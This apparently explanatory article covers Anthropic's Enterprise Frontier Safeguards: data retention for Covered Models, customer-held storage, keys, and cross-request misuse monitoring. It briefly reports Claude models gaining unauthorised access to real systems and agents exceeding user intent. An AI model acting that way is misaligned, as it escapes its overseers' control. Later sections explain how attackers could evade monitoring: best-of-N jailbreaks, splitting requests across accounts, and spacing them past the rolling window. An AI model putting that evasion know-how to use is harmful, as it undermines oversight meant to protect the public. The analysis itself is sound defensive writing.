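# Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: leaving misuse investigation to business customers

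## Background: Mythos-class models and the 30-day retention rule

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is an arrangement for monitoring how businesses use the most capable models from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Software operated by Anthropic or a cloud provider scans a customer's prompts and the model's responses for signs of misuse, such as preparations for a cyberattack. The customer can keep this data in its own cloud storage, and its own staff investigate any alerts the software raises. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026 (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, 2026).

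EFS modifies a rule that Anthropic had made five months earlier. Since 9 June 2026, organisations that want to use Mythos-class models have by default had to let Anthropic or a cloud provider keep their prompts and responses for 30 days, and Anthropic's reviewers may read those that software flags. Anthropic introduced the rule alongside this new tier of models because of what the models can do.

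### One model in two versions

Anthropic sells small, medium and large Claude models called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Fable sits above them, as 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* explained. Anthropic calls this top tier "Mythos-class". Its first member, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in early April 2026, and *Behold Mythos!* describes its distribution since then as strictly limited.

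Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its hacking ability. The company had warned that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. The same skill can help a bank's security team find flaws to repair and help a criminal gang find a way in. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguard sufficient for the model and made wider access depend on whether it could build better ones.

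Axios reported from Anthropic's findings that, in the months before the June launch, Mythos took 31 minutes to produce an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the kernel of Windows, the core of the operating system. The test measured how fast the model turns a known weakness into a working attack, which is a different skill from finding new weaknesses. That speed matters because companies often take days or weeks to install a fix, and until they do, anyone with a working exploit can use it against them.

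Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, dated 1 September, rates their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, from the tier below, on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one.

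*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June, describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are models that read requests or responses and score them for signs of misuse. When the classifiers caught a request on a sensitive topic, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Axios listed the topics as certain requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

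Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the models to secure important software. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Since version 5.1, Fable has also let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, as Anthropic noted in September.

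Fable 5 has cyber capabilities, but classifiers block access to them. Bloomberg Government's headline was therefore imprecise in describing it as a Mythos-like model "without cyber capabilities". A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, could reach some of the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it still has an interest in noticing attempts, and its existing privacy promises to businesses made that harder.

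### Zero data retention

Many businesses use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive responses. They connect to Anthropic directly or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) after the API has returned the response. Other developers offer similar terms to eligible customers. Anthropic now calls its older ZDR arrangement Legacy ZDR, to distinguish it from the version that comes with EFS.

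Under its terms as of June 2026, Anthropic offered zero data retention (ZDR) only to some enterprise API customers, subject to its approval. ZDR also covers the coding tool Claude Code when developers run it with a business's API key. It does not cover the consumer apps, the ordinary chat products for teams and enterprises, or features that require storage, such as uploading files for later use.

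ZDR mattered most to firms with legal duties over the material they handle. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the announcement of EFS, lists privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples of material that only certain people may see. Using a supplier that doesn't store such material also spares a firm much of the work that storage would create in telling its own customers about the new supplier and amending contracts.

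Even Legacy ZDR allowed Anthropic to retain some data. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, but not the conversations themselves, to enforce its usage policy. It also reserved the right to keep content when the law required it or its automated systems flagged it, with a stated limit of two years for flagged chats and sessions. Legacy ZDR therefore allowed some detection. However, as Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, its safeguards screen each request separately, so an attack spread across several harmless-looking requests can pass them.

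### The rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic introduced the label "Covered Model" when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first two models to carry it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the term as a Claude model whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic decides which models carry the label. By early December 2026 there were six: the 5, 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both Fable and Mythos.

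For Covered Models, ZDR stopped being available by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the original text of the rule, requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected only organisations with ZDR, and only where they used the new models. These organisations could turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace (a subdivision of their account) and keep ZDR in the others. If they left retention off, the API rejected their requests to Fable 5 with an error.

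The rule required someone other than the customer to keep a record for 30 days on every platform, but who kept it depended on the platform. Anthropic handled the retained data when a customer used Anthropic's own API or the version of it that Anthropic runs on Amazon's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stayed in the cloud provider's environment.

Under the June text, Anthropic employees could see a conversation in that record only if the automated systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read the conversations using tools that prevented copying and exporting, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. The system automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

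Anthropic's current text, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, keeps the approved reviewers, the log and the automatic deletion, but it is looser than the June text in two places. It gives flagged content as an example of when a person may look at data, whereas the June text listed the only two occasions. It also exempts from deletion any data that automated systems have flagged, rather than data in a safety investigation. Automated systems can flag data by themselves, while an investigation presumably begins with a person's decision, so on a literal reading Anthropic may now keep more data than it first said. Its practice may not have changed, and both versions describe the exceptions as rare.

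Anthropic said it introduced the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example it gave was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. It also cited larger patterns, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns. A provider that deletes each exchange after answering cannot compare it with later ones. In its September announcement, Anthropic added that attackers sometimes use credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It also denied that the rule had anything to do with training models on business data.

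The need to detect patterns across requests is a sound argument for keeping the data for some time. It does not establish that the period should be 30 days, a figure that balances privacy against the possibility that an attacker might work slowly. It also does not establish who should hold the data or who should read it, which mattered more for what followed. Software can compare a thousand requests in a customer's storage as well as in Anthropic's, provided it has access. The June rule combined a retained record, automated monitoring of that record, and review by Anthropic's staff, but the argument directly supports only the record and the monitoring.

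### From the rule to the public beta

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that the retention requirement overrode existing zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. Businesses with these agreements could still use Claude's older models on the old terms, but keeping ZDR meant doing without the best model. Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, and regulated firms in particular found retention difficult to accept.

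InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government export directive temporarily forced Fable 5 offline within three days of the June launch. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed its own way of monitoring across interactions without giving up ZDR, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers and with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The system was not ready, and the company planned to introduce it in phases from later that autumn. Anthropic promised that eligible customers would have ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until then.

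That interim offer fits poorly with the reasoning given in June. If serious misuse is visible only across many requests, then allowing ZDR without EFS meant giving up much of the ability to detect it among those customers. Anthropic presented the offer, which did not mention Mythos, as a way to smooth the transition. It presumably thought the risk tolerable for a limited time, among organisations whose eligibility it had checked, and on Fable, where the stronger classifiers still screened each request.

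The 5.2 models followed on 9 November, and the public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. It covered Anthropic's own platform and its services on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft Foundry to come. Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In practice, customers store this data in their own accounts with a cloud provider.

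The 30-day requirement remains the default for all six Covered Models, and EFS is an optional alternative. A business must apply for EFS through a form, and Anthropic checks whether it is eligible. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that filling in the form does not guarantee access. EFS offers storage in the customer's account, encryption keys under the customer's control and fully automated review (monitoring with no human review by Anthropic) as separate options, so a customer may take one without the others.

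The table compares the three arrangements for a business that uses Claude through an API. The last row applies to a customer that has chosen both its own storage and fully automated review.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and responses | Who detects misuse | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy ZDR (not available for Covered Models unless Anthropic expressly authorises it) | Nobody after the response, except for flagged or legally required content | Anthropic's classifiers, one request at a time | Anthropic, from classifier results and any flagged content it has kept |
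| 30-day retention (the default for Covered Models) | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Automated safety systems, across many requests | Anthropic's approved reviewers, through a logged path |
| EFS (optional, for eligible organisations) | The customer, in its own cloud storage | Automated systems of Anthropic or, on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services, of the cloud provider, across many requests | The customer's own staff, who report back to Anthropic |

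## Where the data is stored and who can read it

EFS moves the record of a customer's prompts and responses from the provider's storage to the customer's, where the provider's software still reads it. The details depend on which parts of EFS the customer has chosen and which company runs the model. The simplest case is a business that uses every part of EFS on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own API service. Suppose the business is a bank, and one of its engineers asks Fable 5.2 to look for flaws in the bank's payment software.

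### From request to deletion

The bank's software sends the prompt to Anthropic's servers, which must process it in readable form to run the model. Fable's classifiers screen the exchange, and the API returns the response. If the bank sends the same long document with many requests, it can use prompt caching so that the model doesn't have to process the document again for each one. Anthropic's servers then hold the model's internal representation of the document in memory for a limited period, which Anthropic does not count as storing the prompt.

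Under Legacy ZDR, the exchange would normally end there. EFS instead adds the prompt and response to Sealed Safety Data, Anthropic's name for the monitoring data that EFS sends to the customer's own storage. At launch, customers could use Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, which rent file storage to businesses. Pogorelec reported, citing an Anthropic article, that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. That wording implies that the provider holds the data for a short period first. A fault in the connection to the customer's storage could presumably lengthen that period.

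Anthropic's monitoring software then analyses the data in the bank's storage. It works on what Anthropic called a "rolling window" of traffic in its September announcement, so it can compare the engineer's prompt with earlier and later ones. The analysis may happen outside the bank's cloud account. Anthropic told customers that if they chose their own storage, their cloud provider would charge them for data egress, which means moving data out of a cloud. This suggests that on the Claude Platform some of the data travels back to Anthropic's systems for analysis, even though Anthropic does not keep it.

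If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The bank's security staff can look up the original exchange in their own storage, but Anthropic's staff cannot, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic does not use the data to train models or classifiers.

It is less clear when the bank may delete the prompt. Covered Models require 30 days of retention, and EFS changes who holds the record, so the bank presumably has to keep the prompt for 30 days. In September, Anthropic did not say how long the rolling window would be. The Stack, a technology news site, reported at the time that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. That is consistent with the 30-day requirement if 30 days is a minimum. A bank could then keep its records for years to satisfy a regulator, and a law firm could delete its own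 on the 31st day.

### Three separate choices

The bank in this example has chosen all three optional parts of EFS: customer-owned storage, a customer-managed key and fully automated review.

When the data is in customer-owned storage, the customer holds it and decides which of its employees can open it. The customer also keeps the audit log and can apply its existing rules for sensitive material.

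A customer-managed key lets the customer cut off access to encrypted data. Anthropic's guide *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes the setup for customers who use Amazon's key service. The customer creates a key in its own Amazon account and attaches a policy that allows Anthropic's systems to encrypt and decrypt with it, but only for data that carries the customer's organisation number. The customer's account keeps full control of the key, and Amazon's audit log shows Anthropic's calls to it.

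Anthropic's software can therefore decrypt data protected by the customer's key for as long as the customer allows it. The key protects only data written after it takes effect. A customer cannot remove or replace a key after attaching it, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. On the Claude Platform, a workspace with a key must also retain data, so a key alone does not give a customer zero data retention.

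Fully automated review means that the customer has switched off a setting called Anthropic Human Review, which lets an approved reviewer at Anthropic open flagged content and decide whether the misuse is real. Only software at Anthropic then reads the content, so the customer has to do any investigation that needs human judgement. Anthropic acknowledged in September that human reviewers are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had told the company that the reviewer needed to be one of their own employees.

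Press coverage mostly emphasised storage. For example, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) summarised EFS as a way to spot misuse across many requests while conversation data stays in the customer's cloud. The review setting probably matters more for catching attackers, because Anthropic's investigators can do little with an exchange they aren't allowed to open.

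The table shows what each combination means on the Claude Platform. The rows for customers who take only one part are inferred from how Anthropic describes the parts.

| Parts taken | Who holds the prompts and responses | Whose staff can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 30-day default) | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Key only | Anthropic, encrypted under the customer's key | Anthropic's approved reviewers, while the key works |
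| Automated review only | Anthropic | Nobody at Anthropic; the customer's staff, if they have their own copy |
| Storage only | The customer | The customer's staff and, presumably, Anthropic's reviewers |
| Storage and automated review, with or without a key | The customer | The customer's staff |

If a customer chose automated review alone, there could be nobody able to examine what a user had asked. Anthropic would hold the prompts, but its staff would not be allowed to read them, and the alert sent to the customer would not include them. The customer could read them only if it had logged its own traffic or if Anthropic gave it a way to fetch the originals.

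A customer that switches off human review also needs a way to check that Anthropic's staff aren't reading its conversations. Encryption cannot provide this check, because Anthropic's systems have permission to decrypt the data. The key's audit log is only a partial check, because Anthropic's systems hold keys in memory for short periods, so an employee could read a conversation without creating a separate log entry.

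Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a more direct check, a feed with an entry for each time an employee views covered content. Anthropic's internal tools create the entries, and the customer receives each one within two business days. An entry gives the employee's department and a reason from a published list, but not the employee's name. Anthropic also writes the entries to a signed, append-only log, still in beta, so that customers can detect later changes. The feed does not restrict access or cover reading by software. A Claude Platform customer that obtained its key through EFS gets the feed automatically when it attaches its first key. A customer that takes EFS without a key would presumably have to request the feed.

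### Withdrawing a key, deleting data or blocking access

A customer that controls the storage and keys can also stop the monitoring. According to Anthropic's general documentation on keys, Anthropic can no longer decrypt a customer's data within about an hour after the customer disables the key. The customer can re-enable a disabled key, but if it deletes the key, Anthropic cannot recover the data it protected.

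A customer that uses its own storage can also delete the Sealed Safety Data or withdraw the monitoring software's permission to read it. Either way, the software would lose access to past data, leaving only the request-by-request screening that Legacy ZDR allowed.

Anthropic probably would not let a customer keep using a Covered Model in this state for long. Its API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations whose settings do not meet the 30-day requirement. If EFS had no similar check, any customer could return to something like Legacy ZDR by disabling its key, which would defeat the purpose of the arrangement. The check's speed would also matter, since a user could keep sending requests until it took effect.

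### Differences between cloud services

The cloud service a customer chooses determines whether Anthropic's systems handle the conversations. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic runs the model and the monitoring. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and all the data stays within its environment, as Pogorelec reported.

| Service | Who processes the data | EFS at launch | Anthropic's Access Transparency feed |
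|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Available | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Available | Available |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Available | Not listed |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Available | Not available |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Available | Not available |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Still to come | Not available |

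A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon can use Bedrock without an additional company handling its conversations, so it avoids the work of adding a supplier. On the Claude Platform, keeping the data in the bank's own storage also removes much of that work, but the bank still has to let Anthropic's software read the data.

The service names can obscure which company processes the data. Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock both run through Amazon's cloud, but Anthropic processes the data on Claude Platform and Amazon processes it on Bedrock. Google Cloud offers both kinds of service under almost the same name, so a compliance officer who knows only that the company uses "Claude on Google Cloud" can't tell whether Anthropic's or Google's software reads the prompts.

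The controls are not identical on every route, although Anthropic said in September that it had designed them to work the same way and promised "equivalent controls" through the cloud partners. Anthropic refers customers of Bedrock and Google-managed Claude to the cloud provider's own controls for a record of human access, and for retention and compliance. A bank on Bedrock therefore has to check Amazon's documentation for the details of its arrangement rather than rely on Anthropic's.

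The September announcement had named Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's equivalent of S3, as one of the places where customers would be able to keep their data, but Microsoft's customers had to wait. Under the default rule, a Foundry customer with ZDR must create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model with 30-day retention.

Anthropic later extended its interim offer of ZDR for eligible customers to Fable 5.2, but limited it to those customers' internal business applications. That wording appears to exclude a company that builds Claude into a product for its own customers.

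### Features that stop working

The three parts of EFS limit which features a customer can use, but Anthropic said in September that they do not change the model's behaviour, API prices or rate limits. Anthropic's documentation for its own API gives the following feature limits, which may differ on other services.

| Feature | Purpose | Under EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Submitting many requests at once and collecting the results later | The API refuses new batches |
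| Claude Managed Agents | Running AI agents through a service that Anthropic operates | The service does not run sessions |
| Structured outputs | Making the response fit a fixed format that other software can read | Stops working with Covered Models if the customer uses its own key |
| Message threads | Continuing a conversation without sending all of it again | The API rejects some requests, so the software must send the full conversation |
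| Files API, code execution, Agent Skills and the MCP connector | Storing files, running code, adding packaged instructions and connecting outside tools | Data that these features handle falls outside EFS |
| Newer versions of web search and web fetch | Finding and reading web pages | Outside EFS unless the developer turns off a filtering step that runs code |

Batches and Managed Agents also stop working if a customer switches off Anthropic Human Review but leaves its data with Anthropic. Batch processing never qualified for ZDR because it requires Anthropic to store data for 29 days. But storage cannot be the whole reason these features stop working, because Anthropic still stores the data in this case. Perhaps Anthropic has not yet connected them to a form of monitoring that works without its own reviewers.

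The loss of Managed Agents could matter most to businesses that want Claude to work through long tasks. Under Legacy ZDR, customers can use a self-hosted version and store the transcripts themselves, but Anthropic does not list that version as eligible under EFS. EFS customers can still build their own agents on the ordinary API. Several tools that such agents need, including those for running commands and operating a computer, work on the customer's own machines and remain eligible.

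Some features that EFS doesn't cover still work, and these need more care than the ones that fail. A developer will notice immediately if the API refuses a batch, but if an employee uploads a confidential contract through the Files API, the request may succeed, and Anthropic will keep the file until someone deletes it or it expires. Code execution can leave data with Anthropic for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features, so a business that adopted EFS to keep its data out of Anthropic's storage would have to disable or prohibit these features itself.

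### The dispute over "zero data retention"

Anthropic markets EFS as a form of ZDR. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, objected to the label in September, before the beta opened. It argued that EFS was closer to "zero data custody", because Anthropic would keep standing permission to read data the customer stored.

In its feature list for EFS, Anthropic says "not stored" means "not stored by Anthropic". By that definition, the label is accurate for a customer who uses its own storage, apart from any exceptions for flagged content, but it misleads a buyer who takes it to mean that nobody keeps a record. A business could decide whether to keep its prompts under Legacy ZDR, but under EFS it has to keep them to use the model.

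*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article about EFS and a similar OpenAI system called Private Safety Processing, proposes asking three questions about any such promise: where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps it, and what it does with it. When a customer uses all three parts of EFS, the data is stored in the customer's cloud account, probably for at least 30 days, and Anthropic's software reads it to look for misuse.

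Anthropic's classifiers already screened prompts automatically under Legacy ZDR. EFS adds repeated access to a stored history, so MindStudio's word "standing" is apt. Storing that history creates risks that Legacy ZDR largely avoided. A court could order the business to hand it over, or an intruder could steal it from the business's cloud account. A month of prompts about clients' cases may be among the most sensitive data a law firm holds.

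Some customers describe the arrangement in much the same terms as its critics. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," and added that this was exactly what the bank had asked for. Another customer said in Anthropic's announcement that its logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". The monitoring software does read the logs, so that statement is accurate only if agreeing to the monitoring counts as wanting this.

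As MindStudio says, EFS is not zero retention in the older sense, and "customer-held retention" would be a more accurate name. But many of the businesses that helped design EFS cared mainly about who held the data and which people could read it, and EFS gives them most of what ZDR did on those points.

### The two-year exception

Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and this right could undermine its promise to keep no copies under EFS. Anthropic's API documentation lists the exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement" and applies it both to ZDR and to the arrangement for data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

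Read literally, the exception covers EFS. Anthropic calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR" on the same page, and the passage contains no exemption for it. Some evidence supports a narrower reading that excludes EFS. The page lists flagged content as something that Legacy ZDR and the HIPAA arrangement do not cover, but has no matching entry for EFS. Anthropic may have written the passage for the older arrangements and not revised it. The narrower reading also fits better with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies after the transfer.

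Flagged exchanges are the ones most likely to need an investigation. If Anthropic could copy them into its own storage, customers would lose control of the material they wanted only their own staff to see.

According to Anthropic's documentation on access records, when the company needs to keep content beyond the normal period, for example to investigate severe harm, it encrypts the content again outside the customer's key. The customer can then no longer cut off access by disabling the key. A person usually reviews the content first, but an automated system can also start the process. In either case, a customer with Access Transparency receives a record of it within two business days. Anthropic does not state there whether its software can preserve data read from a customer's own storage under EFS in this way.

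The answer therefore depends on the customer's setup. The exception clearly applies to a customer who takes only a key, since Anthropic still holds the data. It does not apply directly to Bedrock or Google-managed Claude, where Anthropic is not the data processor and the cloud provider's terms govern flagged content. It is unresolved whether the exception applies to a Claude Platform customer with its own storage and fully automated review. A law firm that adopts EFS to keep privileged documents from Anthropic would need an explicit exemption in its contract.

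## How the automated monitoring finds misuse

Anthropic's safeguards have two layers. Classifiers screen each request as it arrives and can stop a dangerous response before the user sees it. Cross-request monitoring analyses many stored requests together and raises an alert afterwards if it finds a suspicious pattern. EFS adds this second layer for customers that previously had Legacy ZDR. The classifiers presumably work the same with or without EFS, since Anthropic says EFS does not change the model's behaviour.

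### Screening each request

When a classifier flags a request, it can block it or pass it to a weaker model. For Fable 5, Anthropic mostly chose the weaker model, so users whose harmless questions were flagged still got an answer. The switch could be hard to notice, however. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension under US export rules, many users complained that it had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, recounts that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

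An attacker whose request goes to the weaker fallback model can keep working with that model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. Switching models keeps the strongest capabilities away from an attacker, but the fallback model seems easier to manipulate.

Screening is also weak against repeated attempts, because it judges each request separately. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocks the jailbreak that had prompted the export controls "in over 99% of cases". If the figure were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The actual chance is probably lower, because a classifier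 that blocks one version of a prompt will tend to block similar versions too.

Those 300 attempts would make the attacker easy to spot, because few ordinary users trigger a classifier hundreds of times. Anthropic would not need the text of the prompts to notice this. Under Legacy ZDR it kept the classifiers' results, so it could already count how often a customer's requests triggered them. Best-of-N jailbreaking, one of the reasons Anthropic gave for the 30-day rule, is therefore a fairly weak reason to store conversations. Attacks in which no single request triggers a classifier are a stronger reason.

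### What the monitoring looks for

In September, Anthropic gave examples of what EFS looks for: work towards cyberattacks or biological weapons, and evidence that someone is using a customer's lost or leaked credentials. Pogorelec reported that the monitoring can also identify AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into an internal database. Anthropic mentioned fraud among the misuse it had already seen, but did not name fraud as something EFS looks for.

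These categories probably require different kinds of analysis. The software has to analyse a series of requests together to recognise offensive work. A question about how a program handles passwords is ordinary on its own, but it may be part of an attack if it follows several questions about getting into the systems of a company that uses the program.

The software can look for stolen credentials by comparing an account's activity with its history. For example, if a bank's payments team normally asks about the bank's code during working hours, requests at night about another company's systems might come from a thief using the team's API key. Other customers might send the same requests legitimately, so the software would need the account's history to flag them as unusual. Help Net Security called credential theft the case that makes EFS's design worth understanding.

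With agents, the software has to compare what the agent did with what its user asked for. Anthropic had direct experience of this problem. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The monitoring software can read the agent's commands and the results that the customer's software sends back to the model. It probably cannot see anything else on the customer's machines, and it may not know what the agent has permission to do. For example, an agent that opens a payroll database may be exceeding its instructions, or an administrator may have recently given it access.

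Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how the software combines requests. For the default 30-day arrangement, it describes classifiers that examine many requests at once, and EFS probably works similarly. Repeatedly running a large model over a month of a bank's traffic would be expensive, partly because the bank pays its cloud provider whenever software reads the stored data. A cheaper design would score each new request with a small model, keep a running total for each account, and send only suspicious groups of requests to a more capable model.

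### Why single-request checks miss divided attacks

A single API request can contain a whole conversation. Unless a developer uses message threads, the customer's software resends the earlier messages with each new one, so a classifier can take them into account. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new session for each step. The attacker might ask how a program checks passwords in one session, why it crashes on a certain file in another, and for help tidying up a script in a third. A developer could have an innocent reason for any of these requests.

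A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak evidence can accumulate. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and a particular user sends 20 requests, each of a kind that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely to send as an ordinary user.

Before the software sees any requests, the odds that this user is an attacker are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each request multiplies the odds by 1.5. One request raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.015%, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. All 20 requests multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,325, which brings them to roughly 1 to 3, a probability of about 25%.

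If the attacker divides the 20 requests evenly among four accounts and the software cannot connect them, each account shows only five requests. The odds for each account rise by a factor of about 7.6, and the probability stays below 0.1%. (This assumes that the software starts with the same 1-in-10,000 estimate for every account.)

| What the software can connect | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attacker |
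|---|---|---|
| One request | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| Five requests from one of four accounts | 7.6 | 0.08% |
| Eight requests within a limited time window | 25.6 | 0.26% |
| All 20 requests | 3,325 | 25% |

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. Among both attackers and ordinary users, someone who sends one suspicious request is assumed to be no more likely than others in the same group to send another. This is unrealistic, because a security engineer who asks one question about vulnerabilities will probably ask 19 more as part of the job. The 20 requests would then provide much less evidence than the calculation suggests, and the true probability could be far below 25%.

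The assumption can also make the software underestimate the danger. Several requests may look harmless separately but have almost no innocent explanation together, for example because they all concern the same outside company's network. Multiplying separate scores would miss this connection, but software that can read the original text might find it. This is the best argument for storing conversations rather than just the classifiers' results.

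Even at a 25% probability of misuse, three out of four users with the same record would be innocent, so cutting users off automatically would usually punish someone who did nothing wrong. An alert at this level is a reason for someone to investigate, and under EFS that person can be one of the customer's own staff.

An attacker can spread requests over time as well as across accounts, so the undisclosed length of the rolling window matters, as Help Net Security pointed out. If the window is 30 days and the attacker in the example sends one request every four days, the window never contains more than eight of the 20 requests, so the probability never rises above about 0.26%. Anthropic could reduce this problem by keeping a running score for each account after older requests leave the window, although the software could no longer reread their text.

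Misuse can also be hard to find when many people share an account. If a company's internal chatbot sends every employee's requests through one API key, the software may treat thousands of people as one user, and an attacker's 20 requests would be mixed in with many harmless ones. The company could attach a different code to each employee's requests, so that the software could separate them without learning anyone's name.

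### Why monitoring matters more for Mythos

Fable's classifiers block or divert many of the requests that an attacker would most want to make. Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards for Mythos so that vetted organisations can do work such as testing their own defences. A legitimate user can therefore get help with an exploit that Fable would refuse, and so can anyone who steals that user's credentials. Where Anthropic has lifted the blocking, cross-request monitoring is one of the few automated checks left.

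Monitoring is also harder for Mythos. Its legitimate users often send the same kinds of requests as attackers, so each request provides less evidence. Suppose an attacker is only 1.1 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each request, rather than 1.5 times. Twenty requests then raise the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.01% to just 0.07%, and it would take about 85 requests to reach 25%.

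Vetting should reduce the number of attackers among Mythos users, although those users' credentials are also more valuable to steal. The monitoring software would have to rely less on what a request is about and more on its context, such as whether the account's activity is unusual or whether the customer owns the system being tested. The customer often knows who owns a system, but Anthropic's software may have to infer it.

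Speed also matters more for Mythos, because the model produced a working exploit in 31 minutes in one test. A classifier can act before the user receives a response, but cross-request monitoring raises its alert later, and Anthropic did not specify the delay in its September announcement. If the software analysed the data once a day, an attacker could build and use an exploit before anyone received a warning. A late alert would still help the customer limit the damage and close the account.

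### Published accuracy figures

Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor its *API and data retention* page gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for EFS. The available figures are for the classifiers that screen individual requests, and they come from the 5 and 5.1 models.

The 99% figure for Fable 5 measures how often a classifier stops one known jailbreak. It does not show how well the classifier handles techniques Anthropic has not seen, or how often it flags harmless requests.

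Anthropic's June figure, that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, is closer to a false-alarm rate. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called it a "roughly 5% false-positive rate". The two measures differ because some sessions that trigger the safeguards involve real misuse. But if almost all sessions are harmless, no more than about 5% of harmless sessions can trigger the safeguards, so the practitioner's figure is a reasonable upper limit.

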